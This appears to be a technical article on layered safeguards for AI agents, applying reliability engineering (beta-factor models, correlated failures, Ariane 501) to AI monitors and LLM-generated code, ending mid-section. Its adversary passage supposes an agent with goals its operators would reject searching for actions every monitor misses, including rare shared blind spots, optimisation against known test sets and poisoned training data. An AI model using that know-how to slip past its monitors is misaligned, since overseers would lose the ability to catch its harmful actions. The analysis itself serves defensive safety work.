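# Common-Mode Failures and Missing Feedback Loops in Layered Safeguards for AI Agents

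## Layered safeguards for AI agents and how they fail together

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. A chatbot's mistake causes harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent may have sent a payment or deleted records by the time anyone looks. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, uses this difference to argue for monitoring agents while they work. Monitoring is more important when an action has higher stakes or is harder to undo, and when the agent's design gives it more freedom. No single control catches every problem, so Partnership on AI recommends several that work before an action, during it or across many steps.

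A safeguard, or layer, is any measure meant to prevent, detect or stop a harmful action by an agent. A stack of layers can be weaker than it looks because one shared fault can disable several of them at once. A layer can also stop working without anyone noticing, because the other layers stop whatever it misses. Engineers who build reactors and rockets faced both problems long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

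### A coding agent with five safeguards

For example, a company might use a coding agent to maintain its billing software. The agent has write access to production, the live system customers use, so its commands take effect immediately. Five layers of safeguards surround the agent.

| Layer | What reaches it | What it decides | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | The text of a command and the name of its target | Allow, refuse or mark as risky, from a fixed list | Every command not refused, with its mark, to the monitor |
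| AI monitor (a second AI model that reads each action) | The command, the agent's recent steps and its stated reason | A suspicion score | Risky or high-scoring commands to the approver; an alert to the on-call responder if the score is very high |
| Human approver | A short request with the command, the agent's reason and the score | Approve or reject | The answer, which runs or blocks the command |
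| Log, with a weekly reviewer | A record of every command, score and approval | Whether the earlier layers missed something | A ticket to the engineers who maintain the rules and the monitor |
| On-call responder | An alert on a phone | Whether to halt the agent and withdraw its access | An incident report |

For example, someone asks the agent to delete test accounts that nobody has used for a year, and the agent writes a database command that also matches several thousand paying customers. The permission rules mark any deletion in production as risky. The monitor compares the command with the task and, if it works as intended, gives a high score. The approver reads the request and rejects it. If all three miss the error, the deletion starts, and the remaining safeguards can only limit the damage. A responder who gets an alert in time can halt the agent halfway, and the reviewer will find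 the entry some days later.

Both the approver and the responder depend on what software shows them. The approver sees only a request about the database, and the responder sees nothing until an alert arrives. Adding more alerts does not easily solve this, because Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

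### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The term is common in nuclear power. In its safety glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency describes consecutive levels of protection, each available if the one before it fails, and calls their independent effectiveness "a necessary element" of defence in depth.

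Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, apply the principle to AI and illustrate it with a near-disaster. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and only a low-voltage switch still worked. Ee and colleagues conclude that even a handful of layers may be too few. The accident supports at least as well the conclusion that layers can fail together, since the loss of the aircraft disabled three of the four and would also have disabled a fifth that relied on an intact aircraft.

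The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, who developed it in stages over about ten years. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, credit John Wreathall with a direct influence on it. In the version Reason (2000) presented to doctors in *Human error*, each defence is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. Unlike the holes in real cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because an accident requires the holes in many slices to line up for a moment.

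Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, usually with brief effects. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. In the case of the coding agent, an approver who clicks "approve" without reading commits an active failure, while a monitor's alert threshold that somebody set too high months ago is a latent condition.

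Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model both assume that the holes in different safeguards seldom line up. The diagram doesn't explain why, but *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random and harm that occurs when they align by chance. If so, each extra slice would help a great deal. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the United States agency for healthcare quality, cautions that the slices may not be independent. Three checks guard against operating on the wrong side of a patient: labels on the X-ray film, a mark that surgeon and patient agree on beforehand, and a final look at the records and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, haste can weaken all three: the technician mislabels the film, the patient is unconscious and cannot help with the mark, and the surgeon first meets the patient in the operating room.

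*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates how much it matters whether safeguards fail independently. With ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Real systems fall somewhere between, and formulas for joint failure estimate where. Dung and Mai also compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, so it doesn't establish whether the coding agent's safeguards would fail together.

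### Common-cause, common-mode and cascading failure

Engineers distinguish several ways in which components fail together, and small faults in the coding-agent system can produce each of them.

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several components fail, though not necessarily in the same way. Suppose a change to the company's network settings disrupts both the monitor and the alerting service. The monitor can no longer fetch the agent's recent steps, so it judges every command without context and gives inaccurate scores, most of them low. The alerting service can no longer reach the responder's phone.

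The IAEA treats common-mode failure as a type of common-cause failure in which the components also fail in the same way. Suppose the permission rules and the monitor use the same list to identify production databases. If an engineer renames a production database and forgets to update the list, both layers mistake a production command for a test command and let it through, which looks in the log like two checks that agree.

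In a cascading failure, the failure of one component causes the next to fail. For example, a faulty update makes the permission rules mark every command as risky. The approver, whose judgement was sound at nine o'clock, receives four hundred requests that morning and by eleven is approving them without reading.

The categories can overlap. The IAEA lists an unintended cascading effect among the possible causes of a common-cause failure, along with design deficiencies, maintenance errors and natural events. The distinction still helps in choosing a repair. An hourly limit on requests from the rules to the approver would have stopped the cascade. A barrier between the rules and the monitor would not have helped with the outdated list, because the fault never passed from one to the other. The rules and the monitor would have needed separate sources of information.

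### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the loss in enough detail to show how a common-mode failure occurred.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement. One was active and the other ran in parallel as a standby. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby, provided it was working. The two units had identical hardware and software.

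At 36.7 seconds the standby unit's computer stopped. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit stopped for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The summary in *Ariane 501* (1996), a European Space Agency press release, describes the two failures as simultaneous, which for practical purposes they were.

The software in both units was converting a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number depended on horizontal velocity. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where the number had stayed within the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion failed and raised an error, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any error. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but the project had kept it so that the two rockets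 would have software in common.

The engineers had reasons for the decisions that led to this. They had found seven variables at risk of such an error but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. The shutdown rule also made sense for random hardware faults, because the broken unit would shut down and a healthy spare would take over. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" throughout the programme. But both units had the same design error, so the rule shut both down even though their hardware still worked.

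The failed active unit transmitted a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart at 39 seconds.

Nobody had been warned of the fault, although there had been chances to find it. The project partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so no equipment test used it. Simulations of complete flights used software models instead of the real units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the fault. The telemetry was also designed for a single failure, so it could send failure data to the ground only from the first unit to stop. Investigators had to recover the other unit from the debris near the launch pad and read its memory.

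Ariane is an extreme case because two copies of a deterministic program, given nearly the same input, will stop at nearly the same moment. A permission list and a human approver are far less alike. But people make the same mistake with agent safeguards when they count a duplicate as a second layer, even though it protects only against faults it doesn't share with the original.

### Why layers need feedback

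A feedback loop carries information about what happened to whoever can change what happens next. People work very reliably when that loop is short. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen gives the example of driving through Paris at rush hour, where drivers survive because they see the effect of each mistake immediately and correct it.

With defence in depth, when one layer fails, the next one catches the problem, so nothing visible happens and nobody learns that a layer is gone. Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, calls this the fallacy of defence in depth. Faults that cause no immediate trouble accumulate, and the longer they remain, the more likely it is that enough of them will coincide to cause an accident. He therefore expects finding such faults sooner to improve safety more than making them rarer.

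Suppose an update breaks the coding agent's monitor in March, and from then on it scores every command at zero. The approver still stops most dangerous commands, so nothing bad happens for a while. The dashboard shows a long run of low scores, as it would if the agent were behaving well. This is a silent failure, one that gives no sign of itself. If the approver lets through one dangerous command in an average month, the company will probably escape harm if it tests the monitor every week, but probably not if it only discovers the fault in June. The log contains the evidence, but the monitor stays broken until the reviewer recognises the zeros as a fault and tells an engineer who can fix it. Control-loop analysis is a method for finding where this path from evidence to repair breaks.

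Cost pressure makes the problem worse, because a safety programme that works produces no visible results to justify its budget. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues from court reports that the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl happened because organisations had drifted towards an accident under pressure to save money, not because independent failures happened to coincide. Before the Zeebrugge ferry capsized, people in different parts of the shipping company had each made local savings, and none of them could see the state of the defences as a whole. The coding agent's company could drift the same way. One team raises the monitor's threshold to cut false alarms, another loosens the permission rules to avoid delays, and a manager asks approvers to answer within a minute. The demand for speed weakens all three layers, but each team knows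 only about its own change. Anyone assessing such a system has to check what its layers have in common and who finds out when one of them fails.

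## Calculating the risk when safeguards share a weakness

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Suppose the company changes its coding agent's set-up so that the permission rules, the monitor and the approver each see every command and can block it. Suppose also that each has a miss rate of 10%. Multiplying the rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so one harmful command in a thousand would get past all three.

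That figure depends on two conditions. Every layer must be able to stop a command by itself, which was not so in the original set-up, where the rules and the monitor mostly referred risky commands to the approver. If they refer 99% of the harmful commands and the approver wrongly accepts 10% of those, about 10.9% get through in total, slightly more than if the approver had simply read everything. (Engineers keep track of such arrangements with fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to harm.)

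The layers must also fail independently, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely. The rules and the monitor did not meet this condition because they shared an outdated database list.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers in nuclear power and the process industries often correct the product with the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a component fails when somebody needs it. The model assigns a fraction β of that probability to causes that strike all the components at once, and the rest to causes that strike each component separately. If there are n components and any one of them is enough to prevent harm, the probability that all of them fail is about

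βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that a shared cause occurs. The second is the chance that all n components fail independently at the same time. The formula is approximate because it ignores the small chance that both happen.

With Q = 0.1, the share of harmful actions that pass every layer is as follows.

| Number of layers | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
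| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.01% | 2.00% |

At β = 0.1, the miss rate of three layers is about ten times the simple product. A fourth layer of the same kind barely helps, because the shared term stays at 1% however many layers the company adds. Halving β helps much more, cutting the miss rate of three layers from 1.07% to 0.59%. If the shared cause is the database list, the company should give the monitor its own source of database names before it buys a second monitor that reads the same list.

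The two extremes that Dung and Mai calculated are the cases β = 0 and β = 1.

The model assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, which is often too pessimistic for a mixed stack. An approver who recognises the renamed database would still catch the deletion. An analyst could instead apply β = 0.1 to only the rules and the monitor, which gives them a combined miss rate of 1.81%. Multiplying this by the approver's separate 10% miss rate gives 0.18%. This is lower than 1.07%, but it's justified only if the approver has another way to tell which database the command will reach.

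### Where values of β come from

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a 1981 study by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues in which β ranged from 0.07 to 0.4 in the available data. For three layers that each miss 10%, this range gives a joint miss rate between 0.8% and 4%. The same study considered a three-component system that needs two working components and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only 0.5% of the time with a realistic allowance for shared causes.

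Better field data have tended to push β upwards. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They identified dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics had missed and checked which shared a root cause with failures of similar equipment. They recommended β values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment. A 2013 industry handbook had given 5% to 7%, and earlier figures generally rested on expert judgement and nuclear plant data.

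Even these values are rough. The highest, 20% for fire dampers, is based on only 44 hidden dangerous failures across all six installations. Common-cause events affected 23 of them, or about half, so the recommended value depends heavily on how the analysts converted counts into β. For certain equipment, the number of common-cause failures ranged from none at some installations to a great many at others. Hauge and colleagues therefore supply checklists for adjusting β to each site, with questions about design, environment and maintenance. SINTEF's *PDS data handbook* (2021) has since revised the values using more data.

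A value of β for valves doesn't apply to an AI monitor and a permission list. To estimate β for its own safeguards, a company has to record how often they fail and how often several fail for the same reason. Until it has those records, the sensible way to use the formula is to try several values of β and see whether the decision changes.

Another difficulty is that β may change as the layers improve. Suppose engineers halve each layer's miss rate from 10% to 5%, but only by removing faults that the layers did not share. The shared failures still let through 1% of harmful actions, so β has doubled to 0.2 and three layers still miss about 1%. Had β stayed at 0.1, they would have missed 0.51%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether β stays constant or rises in practice. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging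 makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Tuning two monitors on the same test cases could have the same effect.

### Why some harmful actions defeat every layer

The beta-factor model treats joint failure as the result of an event, such as a bad update. But two safeguards that are working properly can still miss the same command because its harm is hard to recognise. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the consequences of this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, for uses such as flight control, where several teams write separate programs to one specification in the hope that the programs won't all contain the same mistake.

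To apply their argument to safeguards, imagine all the safeguards that competent teams might have built for the job, and let m(x) be the share of them that would miss a harmful action x. This share is also the probability that a safeguard drawn at random from this population misses x. Two teams that work without contact amount to two independent draws, so the probability that both of their safeguards miss x is m(x)².

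Nobody knows in advance which harmful action will come next, so the joint miss rate is the average of m(x)² over all the actions that might come, weighted by how often they do. Writing E for this average, the joint miss rate is E[m²]. The variance of m, which measures how much difficulty varies from one action to another, is by definition E[m²] − (E[m])². Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = (E[m])² + Var(m)

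The first term is the naive product, the mean miss rate multiplied by itself. The second term is zero if all actions are equally hard to catch and positive otherwise. So even two safeguards built in complete isolation from each other will, on average, fail together more often than the product predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.25, although neither coin affects the other.

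The gap can be much wider for safeguards. Suppose that 90% of harmful commands are easy to recognise and 10% are hard, and that a monitor misses 1% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. A second monitor, built separately but with the same strengths and weaknesses, also misses 6.9%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.48%, but the share of harmful commands that both monitors miss is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6%, more than seven times as high.

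The reason is that when the first monitor misses a command, there is an 87% chance that the command is one of the hard ones, and so a 52% chance that the second monitor will miss it too. The second monitor catches 93% of all harmful commands, but only 48% of those the first monitor has missed.

Adding more monitors of this kind reduces the joint miss rate slowly, because each one lets through 60% of the hard commands that the earlier ones missed. Bringing the rate below 0.1% takes ten monitors, whereas three would be enough if they failed independently.

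Eckhardt and Lee got a similar result for programs that settle disagreements by majority vote. They assumed an average failure probability of two in ten thousand and asked how many programs would bring the system below one failure in a billion. The independence formula gave five and their own gave seventeen, even though no input in their example defeated more than 10% of the possible programs. The distribution of failures across inputs was illustrative, because they had no data to estimate a real one. Adding programs to a majority vote can make the system less reliable if some inputs defeat more than half of the possible programs. This problem doesn't arise in a stack where any single layer can block an action.

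Multiplying failure rates is most misleading when a safeguard handles nearly everything well. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every possible program handles the same 99% of demands correctly, and a program chosen at random fails on 0.58% of all demands. The product for two programs is 0.0034%, but the true joint failure rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. If all the misses fall within a fraction h of the cases, and those cases are equally hard, the true joint rate is 1/h times the product. By this rule, two similar AI monitors that are excellent on routine commands but poor on the same 1% of commands would fail together 100 times as often as multiplication suggests.

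Operating conditions can also make safeguards fail together, even when the cases have the same content. Littlewood describes a parallel model by Hughes for identical pieces of hardware, such as two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, all pumps fail under a tenth of the conditions and none fail under the rest, so a second pump adds no protection. For the coding agent, a morning with four hundred approval requests could make several layers more likely to fail at once, whatever the commands contain.

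The beta-factor model is a special case of variable difficulty. When a shared cause is present, every layer is sure to fail, and the rest of the time each layer fails independently at a low rate. Adding layers therefore cannot reduce the joint miss rate below the probability that the shared cause is present.

### Safeguards with different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams find the same things hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They considered teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, where each method makes different things hard.

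Let a(x) be the probability that a safeguard built by the first method misses action x, and b(x) the same for the second. By the same reasoning as before, both miss x with probability a(x) × b(x), and the average over all actions is

joint miss rate = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if actions that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If the two patterns of difficulty are identical, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

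In this example, a tenth of harmful commands are hard for each of two monitors to detect, though not necessarily the same tenth. Each monitor misses 60% of its hard commands and 1% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 6.9%. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard commands varies, and it doesn't change either monitor's miss rate.

| Share of commands that are hard for both | Joint miss rate | Compared with the product (0.48%) |
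|---|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 3.6% | 7.6 times |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.9 times |
| 1% | 0.48% | Equal |
| 0% (no overlap) | 0.13% | 0.27 times |

With no overlap, the monitors do better than independent ones would. Each monitor's individual figures are the same in every row, so a company that tests its monitors separately cannot tell whether the pair lets through 0.13% of harmful commands or 3.6%.

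The negative correlation in the bottom row may be hard to achieve in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data and found it positive in one and negative in the other. Littlewood and colleagues describe the negative case as rather contrived and note that establishing it required 42 programs, far more than a real project would have. They see no current way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Using different methods still helps when the correlation is positive, because the pair does better on average than two safeguards with the same individual miss rates built by one method.

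Low correlation can't make up for a layer that misses too much. Suppose the second layer is a reviewer who misses 70% of each kind of harmful command. The reviewer's misses are independent of the monitor's, but the pair still lets through 6.9% × 70% = 4.8% of harmful commands, more than the 3.6% that two identical monitors let through. A reviewer who misses only 50% of each kind would bring the total down to 3.45%, which is slightly better than adding a copy of the monitor, even though the monitor catches 93% of harmful commands on its own.

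All these results are averages over safeguards that teams might have built. A company's actual pair may be much better or worse than the average. Experiments such as John Knight and Nancy Leveson's test of 27 separately written programs confirm that assuming independent failures is a poor default, but they cannot show how often another system's safeguards will fail together.

### Measuring the coincident-failure ratio

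*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring the dependence between components directly, using the coincident-failure ratio, ρ. This is how often two components fail together divided by how often they would if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the components tend to fail on the same cases. The two monitors with identical blind spots have a ratio of 7.6, and the two with separate blind spots have a ratio of 0.27.

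When two safeguards examine the same actions, the company can estimate the ratio with seeded faults, which are known, harmless test cases that it places in the normal workload. For the coding agent, a seeded fault might be a command that appears to delete customer records but only touches dummy ones. Suppose the company sends 1,000 of these commands past both monitors, and each monitor misses 69, including 36 that both miss. If the monitors failed independently, they would both miss about 0.069 × 0.069 × 1,000 = 4.76 commands, so the ratio is 36 ÷ 4.76, or about 7.6.

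Chance variation in the number of shared misses would by itself make any ratio from about 5 to 10 plausible. With 100 seeded faults and four shared misses, the range would be about 2 to 21. Good safeguards are the hardest to assess, because two independent monitors that each miss 1% of seeded faults would both miss the same one only once in 10,000.

Ghanem developed the ratio for a slightly different situation, in which one AI model produces work and another checks it. For an agent and its monitor, a joint failure is a harmful action that the agent takes and the monitor misses. The calculation needs three rates:

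1. How often the agent takes harmful actions. Suppose it issues 200 harmful commands in 10,000.
2. How often the monitor misses harmful actions that somebody other than the agent devised. Suppose it misses 10% of a set of seeded faults.
3. How often a harmful command from the agent gets past the monitor. Suppose this happens with 60 of the 10,000 commands.

The ratio is 0.006 ÷ (0.02 × 0.10) = 3, because the monitor misses 30% of the agent's own harmful commands but only 10% of other people's. The seeded faults must come from a source other than the agent, because if the company measured the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own errors, it would divide 30% by 30% and always get 1.

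A high ratio could mean that the agent and the monitor share a blind spot, but the agent's remaining errors may just be subtler than the seeded ones, in which case any monitor would miss more of them. Ghanem suggests a test that can help separate the two explanations. It keeps the set of faults fixed and compares agent-monitor pairs from the same model family, pairs from different vendors, and pairs in which a conventional program does the checking. If only monitors from the agent's own family do worse on the agent's errors, a shared blind spot is more likely. The company also needs a more thorough check than the monitor to find the errors that the monitor missed.

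Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each class of fault, with a confidence interval, because a checker may be independent of a builder on memory errors and strongly correlated with it on errors in access rights. Ghanem also recommends measuring the ratio again whenever either model changes. These recommendations are sound, but the class ratios can mislead unless the miss rates are reported with them. In the example with identical monitors, the ratio is exactly 1 for both easy and hard commands, and the overall figure of 7.6 comes entirely from mixing the two classes. Someone who saw only the class ratios would think the safeguards were working well together, even though 36% of the hard commands were getting past both.

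Ghanem hypothesizes that models from one family fail together across building, defending and testing, but the article contains no original measurements. The ratio is meant to test this hypothesis, so it is useful even if the hypothesis is wrong.

### When an adversary chooses the cases

The calculations so far treat harmful actions as random. But an attacker who has studied the safeguards will look for actions that all of them miss, and a capable agent pursuing a goal its operators would reject might do the same. Correlations still matter against such an opponent, even though it can deliberately cause a combination of failures that would almost never occur by accident.

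This is a good objection to relying on measurements from ordinary use, but the formulas still hold. Each average in them is taken over a distribution of actions, and the derivations don't require that distribution to come from honest users or from chance. Eckhardt and Lee define every failure probability relative to a "usage distribution", which is how often each input occurs. An adversary changes the usage distribution, and the same formula then gives the new joint miss rate.

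In ordinary use, the two monitors with identical blind spots let through 3.6% of harmful commands. If an attacker sends only hard ones, they let through 36%. The ratio falls from 7.6 to 1 because all the commands are now equally hard, so a company that tracked only the ratio would think its safeguards had become independent, even though their combined miss rate had risen tenfold.

If the monitors have separate blind spots, the attacker's best option is to pick commands that are hard for one of them. The other monitor still catches 99% of these, so only 0.6% get through. Separating the blind spots reduces the joint miss rate by a factor of 60 against this attacker, compared with 28 in ordinary use. Whether the monitors share blind spots therefore matters more when there is an adversary.

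An attacker can exploit the case with the highest value of a(x) × b(x), however rare it is in ordinary use. Suppose the monitors with separate blind spots also share a tiny one, a type of command that makes up one harmful command in 100,000 and that each monitor misses 90% of the time. Their joint miss rate in ordinary use hardly changes, and their ratio stays at 0.27. But an attacker who finds that type of command and uses only that type succeeds 81% of the time. If the attacker uses it for one command in ten and sends easy ones otherwise, the ratio rises to about 8. A ratio measured on ordinary cases therefore gives no upper bound on either the ratio or the joint miss rate under attack.

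More testing of the same sort won't solve this. According to Littlewood and colleagues, if a system handles about 4,600 randomly chosen demands without a failure, we can be 99% confident that it fails at most once in a thousand demands. But that confidence applies only to the distribution from which the demands came, and they warn against carrying a reliability figure from one environment to another. In the example, 4,600 seeded faults drawn from ordinary use would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of including even one command of the dangerous type. To find such commands, testers have to search deliberately for joint misses, as an attacker would. Ghanem adds that an adversary who learns the set of test cases can optimise against it, and advises keeping the set confidential and changing it regularly.

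An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many attempts the company allows. At a joint miss rate of 0.6%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. If someone halts the agent after the first blocked attempt, the chance is 0.6%. The safeguards recognise harmful commands equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether anyone acts on a warning.

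An adversary might change the safeguards themselves as well as the cases they face. The formulas treat a(x) and b(x) as fixed, but Ghanem points out that corrupted training data can affect every model trained on it, which would create a shared blind spot where none existed. A company cannot rule this out by measuring its monitors before the corruption happens.

Some actions can be blocked outright, so their risk doesn't need to be estimated. If the coding agent's account has no right to delete customer records, and that restriction works as designed, the miss rate for direct deletions is zero in every case, and so is the product, whatever distribution the adversary chooses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for this approach more generally. They consider testing alone insufficient where people need very high confidence, and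 propose guarding AI components with simpler systems that engineers can understand thoroughly. Such guards don't cover every harm. A restriction on deletions won't stop the agent from overwriting the same records with wrong amounts, and for harms that no simple rule can define, the company still depends on safeguards whose blind spots it has to look for.

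## Shared errors among AI models that act, check and monitor

Experiments are needed to show how far the blind spots of real AI models overlap. The most detailed measurements come from programs that models have written and test questions they have answered, so the evidence about monitoring is only indirect. The classic experiment was done with students, before such models existed.

### One specification, many programs

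In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of 27 programs that students at two universities had written to the same specification without communicating with one another. Each program read a set of radar points and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

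In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, running 23 models between them, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Of those 48, 27 got all one million test cases right, and the worst failed on 10,469.

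The test for independence starts from each program's own failure rate. Let P₀ be the probability that no program fails on a given case if failures are independent, and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. The expected number of cases that defeat at least two programs is then

1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

which came to about 115. The actual number was 429, some 29 standard deviations higher.

That comparison understates the dependence because it counts a case on which 18 programs fail the same as a case on which two fail. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases and two others both failed on ten more. If two programs fail on the same 419 cases in a million and no others, their coincident-failure ratio is about 2,400.

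Most of the shared errors came from one geometric mistake. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct check uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle the second circle is much larger, so a program can report that the points don't fit when they do. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the output of several agent systems. It also had a good chance of getting through the acceptance tests, because a fault that affects 419 cases in a million has only about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random ones.

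Programs from different agent systems often failed on the same cases. Ron and colleagues could compare failure patterns for 158 pairs of programs from different systems, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases. OpenAI's Codex was the exception because none of its 11 accepted programs failed.

### What voting removes

Engineers who run several versions of a program often use the output that most versions agree on. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and counted how often at least two programs in each trio failed on the same case. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and more than two-thirds of the trios never failed.

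The worst trio still failed 419 times. In any trio with two programs from the group of 18, those two outvote the third on all 419 cases, even if the third is right every time. Voting removes errors that only one program makes, but not errors that most of the programs share. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times in a million cases instead of 131.

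Even the fall from 387 to 131 depends heavily on one bad program, whose 10,469 failures are more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Without it, the mean for single programs is 173, and the published totals imply that voting would lower this only to about 123. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that this kind of redundancy is useful with coding agents. It is useful mainly because it protects against picking an unusually bad program. Someone who had used only Codex would have done better than the average trio, although one attempt per combination of agent, model and language is too few to show that Codex would always do so well.

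Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting on a wider range of tasks. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then measured how much of the gain that independence promises actually arrived:

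effectiveness = (reliability of the group − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

A program or group counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Effectiveness, the share of the expected gain that was achieved, barely changed with group size, at 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five.

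When Nogueira and colleagues changed the prompt, asking models to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution, the programs still failed much the same tests. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the model helped most. If monitors behave similarly, running one model twice under different instructions adds much less protection than a second layer should.

For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues also compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. The average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs. This score equals the correlation between the two failure patterns multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests per problem, the maximum score is 3, so 2.04 means a correlation of roughly 0.7. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the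 average was 3.39. But a typical problem has about 20 edge cases, which raises the maximum to about 4.4, so much of the increase comes from the larger number of tests.

The baseline treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that uneven difficulty is enough to make programs fail together. These scores therefore can't separate a misconception peculiar to AI models from a test that almost anyone would fail, although the loss of reliability is the same in either case.

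To look for causes, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, the correct answer depended on how values were arranged in a grid, and 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs had the same fault. They relied on overall properties such as the size of the grid and ignored the arrangement. So programs can share a fault even when they fail on different tests. Two monitors that miss different commands in a trial could also share a fault, and a company that looked only at how often both missed the same command would then overestimate their independence.

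The best single model, GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.98, and no combination of models beat it. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Combining models can lower reliability because a weaker model can outvote a stronger one.

### When one correct program is enough

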